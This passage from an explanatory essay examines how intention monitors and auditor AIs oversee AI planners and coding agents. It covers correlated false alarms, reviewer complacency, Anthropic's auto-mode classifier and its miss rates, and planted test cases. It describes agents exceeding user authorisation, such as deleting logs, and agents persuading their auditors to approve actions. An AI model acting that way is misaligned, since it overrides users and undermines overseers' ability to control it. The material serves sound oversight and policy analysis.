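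These figures assume that the checks make mistakes independently. Suppose half of the false alarms have a cause that triggers both checks, such as a plan that mentions a hospital in order to avoid it. The second check then leaves about 55 false alarms instead of 10, and only 13 percent of the remaining alarms are real.

Agreement between sources can mislead people in the same way. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon during a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, the snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. The snipers and gunners may have been watching the same movement, in which case the second report added little to the first. Ramos thinks an AI system that pointed out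 contradictions might have helped, but wants people to make the decision.

A detector can also do harm if people come to check only the actions it flags. Suppose that, besides the 10 actions with a harmful aim, another 50 rest on bad data, as the Minab strike apparently did. If a person checks every action and catches half of each kind, 30 bad actions get through. Adding the original detector reduces that to about 25, provided reviewers stop every bad action it flags. But if people then stop checking the other actions, about 50 get through, because the detector wasn't built to detect bad data. An intention monitor could therefore make an operation more dangerous even though it catches nine out of ten harmful aims.

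### Auditor AIs

An auditor AI could read every command and all the written reasoning, apply probes or the Jacobian lens to the activations, and request a full description where something looked odd. It could also run tests that no person has time for, such as rerunning the planner before each strike with the hospital moved away in its input.

The best evidence from everyday use comes from coding. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a second AI model that decides whether the agent may carry out an action without asking the user. Anthropic built it partly because users were approving 93 percent of permission requests. People who nearly always click "yes" are likely to stop reading, though the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most requests are harmless. In tests on real use, the second model wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and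 missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

At those rates, the 10,000 actions above would produce about 48 alarms, 8 of them real, and nearly 2 harmful actions would be missed. That is much more manageable than 109 alarms. But 52 cases is a small sample, and an overeager coding agent may be easier to catch than a planner with a harmful aim.

This auditor checks whether the user authorised an action, without trying to read the agent's intentions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the auditor to approve something. For the agent with the full disk, it would check whether the user had authorised the deletion of "old_runs", not whether the agent intended to get rid of its logs. This suits coding, where users can say what they allow, but it would not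 have helped Maoz's operator, who had authorised the strike.

An auditor that reads the agent's explanations can adopt the agent's point of view, as METR's AI reviewers did with the Hugging Face transcripts. An auditor built from the same model as the agent may also share its blind spots, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. And because people tend to accept a machine's advice, they may stop investigating once an auditor reports "no hidden purpose found".

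Somebody therefore has to test the auditor on cases with known answers. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays they view. An army or hospital could mix prepared plans with a harmful purpose in with the real ones and count how many the auditor and the human reviewers catch. If the true miss rate is about 10 percent, measuring it to within 5 percentage points would take roughly 140 planted cases. A coding company could plant that many in a day. In a war, each planted case takes up reviewers' time, and someone must make sure that nobody carries out a planted strike.

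### What a commander has to know to be responsible

The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS said that operators and their commanders are responsible for using AI lawfully, and that this responsibility does not lie in the software. People on both sides of the argument about opacity could accept that, but they disagree about what commanders must know before it is fair to hold them responsible.

According to the LessWrong reply to Maoz, tested performance is enough. Kahn cites F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a carrier catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more reliably. The Navy's manual tells them to stay out of the control loop but watch the launch closely. They remain responsible for the aircraft.

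A catapult launch has one purpose, though, and the pilot knows what it is. A planner chooses its own means, and commanders can't infer them from its success rate. They need to know what the plan relies on, which they already ask of human staff. This doesn't show that they must also understand how the planner works, which would be a much larger demand.

In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019) questions whether human staff can meet it. In one experiment she describes, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then had to explain their choice. Sometimes the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs. They noticed only a quarter of the swaps and otherwise readily explained a choice they hadn't made. Kovite suggests that AI built to explain itself could be easier to correct than a soldier.

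Her strongest case is the US attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which killed about 40 civilians. A member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. An officer on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people in it were hostile. This assumed that the crew had the right compound. Engineers could rerun an AI planner's reasoning without such an assumption, whether or not the planner gives an honest explanation, but nobody could do this with the officer's reasoning.

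The directive requires both realistic testing and that relevant personnel have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". DiNapoli objects that requiring a human "in the loop" sets no minimum for the quality of that person's involvement. The user who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, for example, was in the loop. DiNapoli would instead use a standard of meaningful human control, established at several stages of a system's development and use.

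Courts can assign responsibility without settling whether humans can know an AI agent's intent. Gervais and Nay give several examples of legal intent that didn't depend on anyone's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably appeared serious. When software agrees to a contract with no person reviewing it, the decision to use the software supplies the necessary legal intent. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, although corporations have no minds. Gervais and Nay would likewise attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it.

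That approach makes machine intentions less important for assigning blame, but readings of them could still affect the outcome of a criminal case. US criminal law often distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. An operator who doesn't know that a plan depends on a hospital does not cause the harm purposely or knowingly. If the operator ignores a monitor's alarm, a prosecutor can argue recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An 8 percent chance that the plan uses a hospital as a means is surely substantial. A 0.9 percent chance is harder to judge, and after a hundred false alarms an operator might sincerely believe there is no risk.

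This gives commanders a reason not to want the monitor, because without one they can say that nobody could have known. A law that required monitoring, or treated failure to monitor as negligence, would remove that advantage.

### Whether any law requires tests of intentions

The US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill in June 2026 that would move the rules closer to what Maoz wants. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons and military AI would have to allow human supervision and intervention, give controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work as expected under realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary, and a central repository would collect reports of failures,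 near misses and unintended behaviour.

These tests all measure performance, so the planner in Maoz's example could pass them. The requirement to record the logic is more promising. If regulators interpreted it to include each target's chance of success with and without the expected civilian harm, Maoz's operator would have seen both figures, 92 percent and 68 percent. Regulators could write that rule without defining what a machine's intention is.

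The June memorandum directs agencies to prioritise research on "steerability", which it defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. It also orders standard methods for testing AI used in national security. But it does not require anyone to find out which objectives a system is actually pursuing, and its definition of "controllability" refers to monitoring a system's operation and outcomes.

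Civilian rules come slightly closer. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, and to publish how they use outside assessors. The European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most capable models to consider tendencies such as power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals, and generally to bring in independent evaluators. Neither measure requires the test of an AI system's intentions that Maoz asks for, though the European code would let an outside evaluator run one.

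A written requirement would still have to be carried out. Eisner (2026) reported in October, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, that a congressional watchdog had found that Pentagon AI projects, some of them weapons, don't always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The office that the Senate committee wants to put in charge of testing also faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.
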